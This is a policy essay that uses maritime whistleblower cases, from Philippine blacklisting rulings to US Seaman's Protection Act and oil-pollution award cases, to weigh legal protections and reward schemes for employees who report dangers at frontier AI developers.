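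### The *White Castle* and the *Grace River*

Philippine courts have dealt with a clear case of attempted blacklisting. On 12 June 1990, Filipino sailors on the *White Castle* took complaints about unpaid overtime and double payrolls to a seafarers' rights centre in Long Beach, California. Fifteen left the ship, which delayed it by a day. They returned the next day but refused to resume work until the master signed an agreement condoning their actions. On 14 June the Japanese owner telexed its Manila agent, Grace Marine, which asked the Philippine overseas employment agency the same day to blacklist all 15. The owner discharged them when the ship reached Japan.

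The government agency largely did what Grace Marine wanted. In December 1991 it suspended the sailors from overseas work for a year, put them on a watch list and ordered them to pay the company $19,114.83. It objected mainly to their going to outsiders before using the grievance procedure in their contracts. A labour commission cancelled the payment in 1994 but let the dismissals stand.

The Supreme Court of the Philippines (1997) reversed this more than seven years after the complaint. The owner's side had argued that the sailors abandoned their posts and left the ship too short of crew to sail. The court found no evidence that they had used force or meant to leave for good, and held that they had reasonable grounds for their complaints. It did not decide whether the payrolls were false. It took their names off the watch list and ordered Grace Marine to pay their salaries for the rest of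 their contracts. If those were one-year contracts, the sailors got about four months' pay. They got nothing for work they might have lost while on the list.

The agency had less excuse because the same court had already rejected similar penalties. In 1978 the crew of the *Grace River* received about $98,000 in extra wages in Vancouver after pressure from the ITF. A government board in Manila suspended them for three years and ordered them to repay most of it, and the company had some of them charged with swindling. In *Resurreccion Suzara v. Judge Alfredo L. Benipayo* (1989), the Supreme Court of the Philippines rejected the board's findings and said that prosecuting the crew was out of the question. These seafarers had asked for more than their contracts promised rather than reported a breach, but the judgment came more than two years before officials suspended the *White Castle* sailors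 for seeking the same kind of help.

### Cases under the Seaman's Protection Act

American law offers stronger remedies, but to fewer seafarers. The Seaman's Protection Act forbids reprisals against people who report safety violations on US-flagged or US-owned ships, anywhere in the world. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Seaman's Protection Act (SPA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*, a guide from the federal workplace-safety agency that investigates these cases, counts blacklisting and failure to rehire as reprisals. It also says the Act covers contractors and job applicants. The engineer from Manila would have no claim, because the ship is Panamanian-flagged and Greek-owned, but could have one if an American company owned the ship.

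John Loftus was master of the Horizon Lines container ship *Horizon Trader*. In October 2011 he told the Coast Guard about repeated electrical fires and other faults, and in August 2012 he sent managers a list of 13 more problems. Two days later, two vice-presidents arrived unannounced at his cabin, and one searched his refrigerator for alcohol. Loftus raised further concerns in February and April 2013. In May, Horizon told him he would not return as master. However, his chief mate had been badly injured on deck that March, which gave Horizon another possible reason to remove him.

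OSHA dismissed Loftus's complaint in 2014, relying on an arbitration that Horizon had won. He appealed to an administrative law judge, who heard the case afresh. The judge awarded him $655,199 in back pay, $10,000 for emotional distress and $225,000 in punitive damages, plus interest and legal costs (US Department of Labor, *John R. Loftus v. Horizon Lines, Inc*, 2016). A review board upheld the award in May 2018, five years after he lost his command, and gCaptain put the total at $1.1 million.

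A second case ended less clearly. In December 2020 the chief mate of the *Safmarine Mafadi* reported faulty lifeboat gear, leaks and other problems to the Coast Guard. Maersk Line Limited, an American subsidiary of the Danish shipping group, suspended him that month and dismissed him in March 2021. OSHA found this illegal and ordered the company to reinstate him and pay $707,759, including $250,000 in punitive damages (US Department of Labor, 2023).

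Maersk contested the finding. According to The Maritime Executive's *Maersk Line Ltd Agrees to Change Safety Reporting After Whistleblower Case* (2024), the company said that the Coast Guard had found no violations, that an arbitrator had called the allegations "neither reasonable nor in good faith", and that it had several reasons for the dismissal. Maersk settled after a hearing in June 2024, compensating the mate and changing its reporting policy without admitting a violation. Official investigators had concluded that the dismissal was a reprisal, but no judge ruled on it. OSHA made a similar finding about a riverboat captain whom St. James Stevedoring had dismissed, and that case also ended in a settlement, according to Maritime Professional's *OSHA Settles Whistleblower Case*.

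Goetsch (2023), in *A Landmark Seaman's Protection Act Development*, counts only a handful of cases under the Act and blames this on company policies that forbid seafarers to report directly to the Coast Guard. Goetsch was Loftus's lawyer and stands to benefit if more seafarers bring claims, but Maersk did have such a policy.

### Allegations and surveys of fear

In February 2023 the crew of the Liberian-flagged *ASL Uranus* asked an ITF inspector in Tacoma, Washington, to help them recover unpaid wages. The owner paid 15 seafarers $73,458 in cash. But according to MTWTU's *ILWU, ITF, help to secure wages, safety of Burmese seafarers* (2023), an account from the unions' side, the shipping line and hiring agents had already told their families that they would have to give the money back. The captain signed a promise that nobody would blacklist or threaten the crew, but they then reported threats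 by phone.

Dockworkers, tug crews and pilots kept the ship in port until a Liberian official had interviewed the crew for four hours and Liberia had detained the ship. The owner and the agency then agreed to new safeguards. No court has tested the allegations, and the account ends before anyone could know whether the agency, based in Yangon, would hire the crew again. The account does show an open registry acting to protect a crew, though with much help from people who could stop the ship from leaving.

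A Catholic seafarers' charity wrote that port chaplains heard of a "palpable fear" of blacklisting, in a letter reproduced in Maritime Professional's *Manning Agency Blacklisting Blights Seafarers* (2012). The charity named no ship, agency or victim.

Surveys suggest that fear is common but not the main reason for silence. In their recruitment-fee survey, IHRB and Turtle also asked why people had not reported the demands. Forty per cent didn't know where to report them, 37 per cent thought it wouldn't help, 22 per cent hadn't known the fees were illegal and 15 per cent were afraid. These percentages describe roughly 650 people if only those who had kept quiet about a demand answered the question. The most frightened seafarers may also have avoided the survey. Neither this survey nor the older one about cooperating with accident investigators shows how many seafarers lost work after complaining,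 so nobody knows how common blacklisting is.

### Licences and liability for agents

A labour-supply state can refuse to renew an agency's licence, and it can make the agency pay when the shipowner doesn't. The second power is very useful to a seafarer who can't afford to sue in Greece or Japan. The *White Castle* sailors could collect from Grace Marine in Manila without pursuing the owner abroad. The Convention only recommends this liability, but it requires agencies to have insurance or a similar arrangement to compensate seafarers for certain losses.

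Agencies don't always accept liability for unpaid wages. Global Marine, another Manila agency, told the ITF that only the shipowner was liable for four seafarers' wages, although Philippine rules make the agency liable too. It settled one claim for $3,000, or 38 per cent of the $7,933 owed. Someone who needs money now may accept such a settlement rather than wait years for a judgment.

PortNews reports that in September 2025 India's shipping regulator barred 86 foreign vessels from hiring Indian crews after finding abandonment, unpaid wages and fraud, and demanded explanations from several licensed agencies linked to them. Telangana Today's *India cracks down on vessels abandoning seafarers at foreign ports* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the regulator had blacklisted 88 ships and restricted another 278. India can do this without catching the owners because it controls recruitment at home.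 But an owner can hire a crew in another country, and it is too early to say whether the lists have reduced abandonment.

The ban on recruitment fees is in the same part of the Convention as the ban on lists, so its enforcement gives some idea of how well states control agencies. In IHRB's survey, crewing agents were involved in 62 per cent of the cases where someone demanded a fee. States probably enforce the ban on lists even less well, because an agency that quietly passes over a name, unlike one that asks for money, may leave no witness.

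These states also have mixed motives. They want foreign owners to keep hiring their citizens, much as a ship register depends on owners' fees. Grace Marine appealed to this interest when it told the government that the *White Castle* sailors had damaged the reputation of all Filipino seafarers. If a treaty gave India a role in protecting Indian researchers at foreign AI companies, Indian officials could feel similar pressure not to upset a large employer.

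### Hiding a name and paying for a loss

Confidentiality protects people before any reprisal, because an employer that doesn't know who complained can't single that person out. Compensation comes only after the reprisal, and only if the person can prove what happened. A seafarer who never hears from the agency again after complaining has often lost confidentiality and can't get compensation for lack of proof.

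Crews may also expect more confidentiality than they will get. Seafarers' Rights International (2014) tells crews that they have a right to confidentiality throughout the on-board procedure, but the Convention guarantees it only for the advice they receive. An engineer who relied on that summary could file a complaint without expecting the chief engineer to read it.

In a small research team, as on a small ship, a manager may guess who reported a concern, and may guess wrong. A manager who can't tell might stop giving the whole team sensitive work, so keeping one person's name secret can lead to reprisals against everyone on the team. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, therefore recommend protecting anyone whom the employer perceives as a whistleblower. OSHA similarly treats it as enough that an employer "knew or suspected" who had reported.

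Anonymity can also weaken a later retaliation claim, because the employer can say it did not know who made the report. An insider who first reports anonymously should be able to prove authorship later, for example with a dated receipt from the authority and a code that only the insider holds.

### Eight remedies and who could order them

All eight remedies below come from Ganz and Koch and from Gitau and colleagues' analysis of the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill already contains some of them. The table matches each remedy to a failure in the maritime cases.

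| Remedy | Failure at sea | Who could order it for AI insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing-factor test | A real accident can hide a reprisal | The state whose employment law covers the job |
| 90-day presumption of reprisal | Seafarers have to prove what a distant owner or agent was thinking | The same state |
| Rapid reinstatement | OSHA took 28 months to order the Maersk mate's return | The same state |
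| Protection of unvested equity | The *White Castle* sailors got nothing for lost future work | The workplace state against the local employer; the parent's home state against the parent |
| Visa protection | A crew can't stay in the country that would protect it | Only the country where the insider lives |
| Ban on silencing clauses | Maersk required staff to tell the company first | The workplace state, or a market state as a condition of sale |
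| Revenue-based fines | US law caps punitive damages at $250,000 | The United States, or a market state such as the EU |
| Ban on blacklisting | An agent can refuse work without giving a reason | The state where the next employer hires |

### Proving the reason

Under the contributing-factor test, the worker must first show that the report more likely than not played some part in the employer's decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. The judge used this test in Loftus's case, and Horizon lost because it couldn't prove the second point.

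SB 53 and the federal bill already include the test, so adopting it would make more difference in Britain. A British whistleblower claiming unfair dismissal must show that the report was the only or main reason. If a manager dismissed the London tester partly because of a warning but mainly because of missed deadlines, the tester would lose that claim. A tester in San Francisco would win unless the company could prove it would have dismissed them for the deadlines alone.

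Frontier developers can reasonably object that they must be able to remove anyone who mishandles model weights or test results that could do great harm if they leaked. An employee who expects to be dismissed for misconduct could quickly file a safety report and make the dismissal look like a reprisal. The company would then need very strong evidence to defend a decision it may have made in a hurry.

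The test still allows such dismissals. If a company's logs show that a tester copied model weights to a personal drive, and it has dismissed others for doing that, it should win even if the tester reported a danger the day before. The case should be much harder to win if the company normally gives a warning for the same conduct. OpenAI would face this comparison with its past practice if the researchers it dismissed in October 2026 sued and passed the first step.

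Legislators could help both sides by saying what an insider may take. A sensible rule would protect copying documents reasonably needed for the report and giving them securely to an authorised recipient. It wouldn't protect taking a whole folder in case something in it proved useful, or sending a weapons test to a journalist.

The 90-day presumption would make the first step easier. If an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, the law would assume that the report was the reason unless the employer proved otherwise. California adopted this rule in an earlier law, SB 497, and Gitau and colleagues want to add it to the federal bill. The rule would have fit the case of the *White Castle* sailors, whose employer discharged them two weeks after they complained.

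But the 90-day presumption would not help an engineer who complained in the second month of a nine-month contract, because the 90 days would end long before the agency had to decide whether to rehire. An AI company could likewise wait to retaliate until day 91, or until an evaluator's contract ended. Safety testers on permanent contracts, by contrast, report dangers so often that the presumption might cover almost any dismissal, including a deserved one.

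The presumption would work better if it differed for the two groups. For contractors, the 90 days should start when the contract ends, so that the presumption covers a decision not to renew. For safety staff who report risks every week, the presumption should only require the employer to produce its reasons and records, and the ordinary test should decide the rest. If the law covers contractors at all, many short-term evaluators would gain more from the first change than from anything else in the proposals.

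### Getting the job back quickly

The Seaman's Protection Act allows OSHA to order reinstatement before a final decision, but only after OSHA finishes its investigation. An employer's objection doesn't automatically suspend the order. Under the procedures set out by OSHA (2016), the case can then go to a judge, a review board and a federal court. The Maersk settlement doesn't mention the reinstatement that OSHA had ordered a year earlier.

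An AI tester can't wait 28 months, because by then the company will have released the model and probably several newer ones. Ganz and Koch would let courts grant temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that a reprisal occurred, and would keep that relief in force during an appeal. Britain already has a similar remedy, which lets a dismissed whistleblower ask a tribunal to keep the contract, and therefore the pay, running until the hearing. But the request must arrive within seven days of the dismissal, which is little time for someone who has just lost a job and may not have a lawyer.

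A developer will strongly resist restoring system access to a tester it suspects of leaking, and sometimes it will be right. The court could instead order the company to keep paying the tester, let their shares continue to vest and maintain any visa sponsorship. This would remove most of the financial pressure to settle cheaply, but it wouldn't put the tester back in a position to notice the next danger.

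### Shares and visas

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median total pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. An engineer on that pay would lose roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year if a court replaced only the salary. The federal bill would double back pay but doesn't specify whether that includes unvested shares. Courts haven't settled the question, though one held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages.

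Gitau and colleagues would include equity in the back pay to be doubled. Including it is plainly right, but a court would do better to order the company to let the shares vest on schedule than to guess their future price. Doubling the equity is harder to justify, because the award could depend more on the company's share price than on how badly the company behaved. A fine can deter the company more predictably.

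Even this protection may not cover the London tester, whose shares probably come from the Californian parent. Congress or California would have to specify that the remedy applies to shares a parent company gives to staff of its foreign subsidiaries.

For an insider on a work visa, dismissal can also mean leaving the country. In the *White Castle* case, US immigration officials revoked the sailors' landing permits when they stayed ashore and escorted them back to the ship the next day, so they had to sail with the master they had complained about and rely on his promise.

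Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing a visa petition because of a protected report should count as a reprisal. An insider who made a credible showing that a reprisal had put their status at risk could stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while the complaint was pending. Ganz and Koch would instead ask whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the reported wrongdoing took place. The first test is better because experts may need months to assess an AI danger, while immigration officials can quickly check that someone made a report and that the employer then withdrew sponsorship. A few people might file weak reports to stay longer, but requiring documents for both the report and the withdrawal would limit that.

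The United States could do this only for people living there. The London tester would need a similar rule from the British government. The remedy wouldn't help a contractor working from Bengaluru, who wouldn't need a visa.

### Silencing clauses and fines

Making a silencing clause void doesn't by itself stop a company from using it. Rights under the Seaman's Protection Act can't be waived by contract, but Maersk kept a policy from 2017 that required staff to tell the company before they contacted the authorities. It cited a breach of this policy as one reason for dismissing the mate. The settlement described by the US Department of Labor (2024) required Maersk to remove the requirement, train supervisors and, for two years, give seafarers on its US-flagged ships a fact sheet about their rights.

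As drafted, the federal AI bill would have the same weakness. It would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but not from asking staff to sign one that seemed to forbid such reports. OpenAI's old exit agreement could have frightened people even if no court would have enforced it. Gitau and colleagues would therefore ban clauses and policies that impede reporting, following the rule the SEC already applies to companies it regulates. To comply, a developer could add a clear exception for protected disclosures and keep the rest of its confidentiality rules.

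The proposed fine is up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, or 200 times the cap on punitive damages in the Seaman's Protection Act. The punitive damages against Horizon and Maersk were large for a single seafarer's case, but a frontier developer could pay them from its annual budget for one engineer.

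Fines of this size might also lead an honest employer to settle a weak claim because it couldn't risk losing. Regulators should keep the highest fines for senior managers' deliberate reprisals, or for contracts that silence many people at once. Gitau and colleagues also propose prison terms of up to five years for individuals in the worst cases, though they expect the threat to matter more than prosecutions. The Seaman's Protection Act already makes managers personally liable for compensation, which seems a more proportionate place to start.

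### A ban on blacklisting

The federal bill already forbids employers from blacklisting workers, but it covers current and former employees and contractors, not job applicants. It would probably apply if OpenAI warned another developer about someone who had left, but might not if that developer then rejected the person because of the warning. Ganz and Koch would protect applicants too, as the Seaman's Protection Act does.

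Even a broad ban would be difficult to enforce. No frontier developer is publicly known to keep a blacklist, and there are so few developers that none would need one, because a manager could do the same damage by phoning a former colleague. British officials uncovered the construction industry's blacklist in 2009 by searching the office of the firm that kept it, but an applicant who receives only a polite rejection has no power to conduct such a search.

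Neutral references would help somewhat. The Maersk settlement requires the company to remove the dismissal from the mate's employment file and to give a neutral reference if asked. A court could order the same for an AI insider who wins a claim, and forbid managers from adding informal comments. Courts shouldn't do this in every case, because a developer about to give someone access to its model weights has a legitimate interest in knowing whether that person stole from their last employer.

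A regulator could also look for patterns, as a labour-supply state could with its agencies' registers. It could ask former insiders who made protected disclosures whether they had found work in the field, and compare them with colleagues who left at the same time. The numbers at one company would be too small to prove much, but data from across the industry over several years might show whether people who report dangers find it harder to get another job. If so, the regulator would have grounds to demand hiring records from the companies that rejected them.

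## Paying people who report across borders

A court that reverses a reprisal can at best return an insider to where they would have been without it, but the US Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships can leave a witness much better off. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly violate MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Under the US Code's *Penalties for violations* (2018), the court may pay up to half of the fine "to the person giving information leading to conviction".

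A witness can receive a pollution award wherever they live and whoever employs them. The engineer from Manila, whom the Seaman's Protection Act doesn't cover, could receive one if the ship entered an American port with false records.

These awards are a closer match for AI than most of the maritime system, because the harm falls on outsiders and few insiders know about it. However, they don't concern wages or working conditions, and the MLC offers nothing similar. According to Whistleblowers Blog's *A Whistleblower Exposed Illegal Dumping by Princess Cruise Lines*, regulators say the six to eight people in the engine room are often the only ones who know what happens far from shore. The number of people at an AI company who know about a dangerous test result can be just as small.

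### Why a false record book matters

Water mixed with leaked oil collects in the bottom of a large ship. The crew may pump it overboard only after a separator has reduced its oil content to 15 parts per million or less. Otherwise they have to burn it or pay to unload it in port. Some engineers save money by using a "magic pipe" to carry the waste around the separator and into the sea. They hide this by falsifying the Oil Record Book, where they must log every discharge.

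The United States generally can't prosecute a foreign ship for dumping oil off England. But its regulations require large commercial ships in American ports, whatever flag they fly, to have an accurate record book, which Coast Guard inspectors rely on. A ship that arrives in New York with a false book therefore commits an offence in New York, wherever the unrecorded discharge took place.

### The *Caribbean Princess*

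In August 2013 Christopher Keays, a 27-year-old Scottish engineer, was working on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess*, his first job since college. The ship was American-owned and registered in Bermuda. On 26 August its engineers used a bypass known as a magic pipe to discharge about 4,227 gallons of oily waste some 23 nautical miles off the English coast. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) sets out the facts that the company later admitted. Keays filmed the pipe and photographed a control-room screen showing a tank emptying faster than the separator could have treated the waste. He resigned, left the ship at Southampton and gave the evidence to Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency.

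The ship's officers learned from a Bermudan surveyor, who was on board for another reason, that British inspectors were coming. They removed the pipe and ordered the crew to lie. After the inspection, the chief engineer called a sham meeting about the allegations and held up a sign that read "LA is listening", because the company's headquarters might hear them through a recorder in the room. *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*, from the US Department of Justice, describes the sign.

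The British agency had photographs of the engine room before and after the pipe disappeared. It sent them to the US Coast Guard and asked for help because the ship was due in New York. Some of the crew lied again when American inspectors boarded on 14 September. Investigators eventually established that the ship had been making illegal discharges since 2005 and found other violations on four more of the company's ships.

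Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and in April 2017 a judge in Miami imposed a $40 million penalty and awarded Keays $1 million. This was the most the law allowed, but only 2.5 per cent of the penalty. Of the $40 million, $27 million was a fine for conspiracy and $10 million was for community projects. Only the $2 million imposed under the pollution Act counted towards the award, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Concerning Whistleblower Award* (2017). The US Department of Justice's *Information* (2016) shows that this $2 million was for four false record books in Florida. The discharge that Keays reported appears in the charges only as part of the conspiracy.

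So a witness's award depends partly on how prosecutors and the company divide the fine among the charges in plea negotiations, in which the witness takes no part.

| What the case needed | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Keays and the British agency, followed by American investigators |
| Jurisdiction | The United States, because the ship brought false records into its ports |
| Penalty and award | A court in Miami |
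| Protection of Keays's job | Nobody; he had already resigned |

Bermuda, the flag state, appears in the agreed facts almost only through its surveyor. Britain received the report and the United States punished the company. This worked because the British agency was willing to send its evidence abroad and the American authorities could charge an offence under American law. The London researcher would need roughly the same arrangement if the managers responsible were in California.

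### How much courts pay

The law sets a maximum award but no minimum. Judges have used that freedom very differently.

| Ship | Fine under the pollution Act | Award | Share of that fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Caribbean Princess* (2017) | $2 million | $1 million | 50% |
| *Diamond Queen* (2020) | $1.5 million | $375,000 | 25% |
| *Nederland Reefer* (2020) | $900,000 | $25,000 | 3% |

On the *Diamond Queen*, Emmanuel Nestal showed inspectors a valve they wouldn't normally have checked and handed over a falsified log. Prosecutors asked the court to award him the full $750,000. In *United States of America vs. Misuga Kaiun Co. LTD* (2020), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida halved that amount, noting that Nestal had taken part in at least one discharge and that other crew members had also cooperated. The judge wanted to avoid "a windfall" and observed that the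 largest award to one person among the cases prosecutors cited, which apparently didn't include Keays's, was $350,000.

The judge also reasoned that Nestal needed less money because the company had promised not to retaliate. This is unconvincing because the promise did not bind the many other companies where Nestal might have to look for work.

The crew member from the *Nederland Reefer* gave inconsistent or inaccurate answers at first, but later helped show that the record book was false. In *United States of America v. Chartworld Shipping Corp. et al* (US District Court for the District of Delaware, 2020), the judge called the information useful but awarded $25,000 of a possible $450,000 because the witness had been slow to cooperate. A reduction for delay makes sense, but one this large could discourage a frightened sailor who lied at first from later telling the truth.

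### Do awards bring in reports?

Whistleblowers have raised 76 per cent of American ocean pollution cases since 1993, according to Transparency International's *Merchant Sailors expose Fraudulent Bilge Dumping*. In a study of 100 settlements described by Whistleblowers Blog, fines totalled $177 million and payments to whistleblowers totalled $33 million.

That doesn't show that the money made them report. Keays took his evidence to a British agency and later told the judge that his actions were "an automatic response to wrong", according to BBC News' *Scots whistleblower awarded $1m for pollution evidence*. So the best-known award may have gone to someone who would have reported anyway. Other sailors may have come forward because they heard about his $1 million, but nobody seems to have measured this.

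A newer programme gives slightly better evidence. In 2025 the US Justice Department began offering rewards for reports of criminal antitrust violations, such as price-fixing. It has since paid its first reward, $1 million from a $3.28 million fine for rigging bids in online used-car auctions. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) quotes a department official who says the offer led to a "frenzy" of new reports. The official has an interest in the programme's success, and many of the reports may be useless, but the timing suggests that money prompts people to report.

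There is less evidence that awards stop the offences. When Princess pleaded guilty, a senior prosecutor complained that the company had ignored the warning from earlier cases. Those cases had by then produced more than $400 million in criminal penalties (Cruden, in *Assistant Attorney General John C. Cruden Delivers Remarks*). Princess later broke the terms of its probation twice. The second time, it had failed to maintain an independent office for internal investigations, and it paid another $1 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*.

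Other companies are still being caught. *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a ship manager and the owner of the *MSC Samira III* pleaded guilty in September 2026 to hiding illegal discharges. By November the Coast Guard was investigating a cruise ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Investigates Possible "Magic Pipe" Case on MSC Poesia*. Such prosecutions could mean that dumping remains common or that more witnesses are reporting it.

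### What a case costs the crew

American authorities can keep a ship in port until its owner gives security for a possible fine. To get the ship back, owners often agree to leave some of the crew behind as witnesses and to pay their wages and lodging. These sailors can spend months in a hotel, far from their families and unable to take their next contract. Some of them never reported anything and will get no award.

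The Act softens this a little by sending any part of a penalty that doesn't go to an informant to the Abandoned Seafarers Fund, according to the US Code's *Penalties for violations*. The Coast Guard can use the fund to support seafarers whose employers have abandoned them in the United States and who are witnesses to maritime crimes. Princess's penalty included $1 million for the fund. Paying for a witness's hotel room doesn't make up for missing a child's birth, though. Witnesses in an AI case should rarely need to be held, because a court can record their evidence early and let them go home.

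Reporting can also end a career. Keays wrote to the judge that he had not considered that his career "may be over before it barely started". He waited more than three and a half years for the award. By then he was working in Spain, and he said the money would give him financial security.

Shipowners' lawyers argue that awards tempt sailors to let pollution continue until the ship reaches an American port, or even to stage a discharge themselves. The Greek ship manager Efploia also argued that Salvador Lopes, a third engineer, should have told the company first. He had already received $462,500, and a second payment of the same size was at stake (The Employment Law Group's *Whistleblower Awarded $462,500 for Alerting U.S. Coast Guard of Major Pollution Violation*). That argument is weak when the chief engineer ordered the dumping, because a warning gives the officers time to remove the discharge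 pipe, as they did on the *Caribbean Princess*.

The worry that rewards encourage delay is more reasonable, because a sailor who persuades the captain to stop dumping gets nothing, while one who keeps filming until the ship reaches Louisiana may get half a million dollars. But people don't always wait. On the tanker *P/S Dream*, one crew member sent the Coast Guard videos of a discharge, and another came forward with a recording when the ship arrived. The court could award them up to $500,000, according to Marine Log's *Whistleblowers could collect $500K in tanker pollution case*.

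Inventing a violation outright is harder in pollution cases because investigators can look for oil in the pipes. More than six months after Keays left the *Caribbean Princess*, investigators removed a valve that other witnesses had described and found it full of black oil. An AI insider could more easily mislead an investigator by choosing the ten worst answers from a test of ten thousand. Anyone assessing a claim for an AI award would need the whole test, not just the insider's selection.

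### Securities awards to people abroad

The SEC, the US financial regulator, runs a larger reward programme that also accepts reports from abroad. It pays between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. Unlike a judge in a pollution case, the SEC must pay every eligible whistleblower. It also publishes its award decisions without names, whereas the orders for Keays and Nestal identify them to any future employer who searches for them online.

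In 2021, 20 per cent of the SEC's awards went to people outside the United States, according to AIWI, which shows that being abroad does not rule out payment. The figure is five years old, and a single year's share can vary a lot when a programme makes relatively few awards.

The programme's protection against reprisals is more limited than its awards. American courts have refused to apply its ban on reprisals to cases that arose abroad, such as Liu Meng-Lin's at Siemens in China. Even inside the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the ban covers only people who have reported to the SEC. A tester in San Francisco who tells only a manager, or only the EU AI Office, can't rely on it. The London researcher could receive a large award for reporting to the SEC, yet have no American claim if dismissed for doing so.

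The programme is useful to AI insiders only when the danger they report also involves a securities violation. A developer might have committed fraud if it told investors that a model had passed safety tests it had failed, even if the developer's shares aren't listed. But if it made no false statement about a dangerous model, it probably hasn't committed fraud.

### What an AI award would reward

No government appears to offer awards for reporting dangerous AI models. The EU AI Office pays none, as AIWI points out. California's SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act provide for compensation after a reprisal but not for awards. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring government approval for the most capable models, recommends stronger whistleblower protection, but its summary doesn't mention awards. The closest proposal in Congress is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act,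 a 2025 Senate bill that would pay people who report illegal exports of advanced AI chips. Chip smuggling is already an offence with large fines. For dangerous models, legislators would first have to decide which offence's fines should fund the awards.

A state could adapt the Oil Record Book approach to AI by requiring each developer that sells there to file an accurate account of its safety tests, including tests done abroad, and fining any developer that leaves out a serious result. The state would only have to show that the developer gave the state's regulator a false document, which is much easier to prove than that a model was too dangerous to release. It wouldn't have to claim authority over a laboratory in another country. The London researcher could supply the missing result, and the state that received the false account could pay the award.

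SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers for giving it misleading information. Neither law entitles the person who exposed the violation to a share of the fine. Adding that right would be a modest change. Payments wouldn't have to depend on criminal convictions, because the American pollution law also allows them from civil penalties.

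A false-record offence doesn't cover a company that records a danger honestly and releases the model anyway. If no other rule forbids the release, there is no fine from which to reward the person who gave the warning, however valuable it was. An award financed by fines also pays nothing if a tester persuades managers to correct a false safety account before they file it, because the company has then committed no offence. A tester who says nothing until the false account reaches the regulator could become rich. In shipping, that delay might mean another tank of oily water in the sea, but with a model that helps people make biological weapons, it could lead to many deaths.

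Two changes would reduce the problem. The regulator could pay a larger share of the fine to people who report before a release and cut the share of anyone who waited without a good reason. Fear of dismissal and time spent getting legal advice should both count as good reasons. The regulator could also put part of every fine into a fund, like the one for abandoned seafarers, that pays lawyers' fees and living costs for insiders who gave a serious warning about a danger that broke no law. Payments from the fund should be modest, perhaps a year's ordinary salary, because experts may disagree for years about whether the danger was real, and a prize of several million dollars would attract people willing to exaggerate it.

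### Would the money be enough?

An award of $375,000 is many years' income for most seafarers. Frontier AI staff earn so much that a similar sum might not persuade them to report. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so an award of half the maximum would be $500,000, less than the median annual pay of about $557,000 that Gitau and colleagues cite for engineers at Anthropic.

Suppose an engineer on that pay expects to lose three years' income, about $1.7 million, by reporting and sees a one-in-five chance that the report will lead to a fine. The award would have to exceed $8.4 million for the engineer to expect to break even. European fines could fund awards of that size. The maximum fine for a company with $5 billion in revenue would be $150 million, and 10 per cent of that would be $15 million. But the insider can't know in advance whether the Commission will impose the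 maximum, and the money would probably arrive years after the insider first needed it.

Money also can't renew a visa or put a tester back on the team that examines the next model. An award should therefore never be a reason to weaken employment protection or to reduce court-ordered compensation for lost salary and shares. The *Diamond Queen* judge made the opposite mistake by treating a promise of protection as a reason to cut the award. An insider who loses a job for exposing an offence should get both the award and the compensation, because the two payments are for different things.

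The best argument for an AI award is that it can help people whom employment law does not protect. An independent contractor in California, an unpaid outside evaluator or a tester hired through an agency in Bengaluru may have no job to be reinstated to and no claim against the developer. They probably earn less than the developer's own engineers, so a few hundred thousand dollars would matter more to them. A regulator can pay them without deciding which country's employment law applies, just as the court in Miami could pay a Scottish engineer who had left a Bermudan ship in England.

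## A treaty, a national law with foreign reach, or binding contracts

A tester in Bengaluru can receive a whistleblower award as easily as one in London, but usually only after a company has paid a fine. Insiders in every country also need protection that starts on their first day at work. Governments could provide it through a treaty modelled on the Maritime Labour Convention. One government could instead pass a law covering a developer's staff worldwide, much as the Seaman's Protection Act covers crews of American-owned ships anywhere. Or developers could promise it in contracts that their workers can enforce, as many shipowners do in agreements with the International Transport Workers' Federation.

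### How the MLC won support

Over the eighty years to 2001, the ILO had written dozens of separate conventions and recommendations for seafarers. According to *The Maritime Labour Convention, 2006 Consolidates Seafarers' Labour Instruments* (Doumbia-Henry, Devlin and McConnell, 2006), the rules were good in substance, but many states had never ratified them and enforcement was uneven. Meanwhile, rules on ship safety and pollution were getting stricter, which raised the fear that crews would become the only cost shipowners could still cut.

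Shipowners and unions jointly asked for a single treaty in January 2001, and government representatives backed the idea in December. All three sides then spent nearly five years on the text. They settled the hardest subjects, including social security, employers' liability and complaint procedures, before the final conference, where delegates proposed few amendments. The conference adopted the treaty by 314 votes to none, with four abstentions, according to *ILO adopts sweeping new charter for maritime sector* (2006), a report from the European trade union institute ETUI-REHS.

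Doumbia-Henry and colleagues credit the long negotiation for the easy passage. They worked for the ILO or advised it, so they are hardly neutral, but their explanation is plausible. Consolidating older conventions probably helped too, because negotiators could argue about how to enforce a seafarer's right to rest without reopening whether the right existed.

The treaty also leaves states some choice of method. Its main duties are compulsory, such as the duty for every ship to carry a medicine chest, but the detailed guidelines on how to look after the chest are not. A state that can't apply a compulsory standard as written may use a national rule that is "substantially equivalent". The ILO text lets the state judge whether its own rule qualifies, which makes it easier to ratify the treaty but also to evade a duty.

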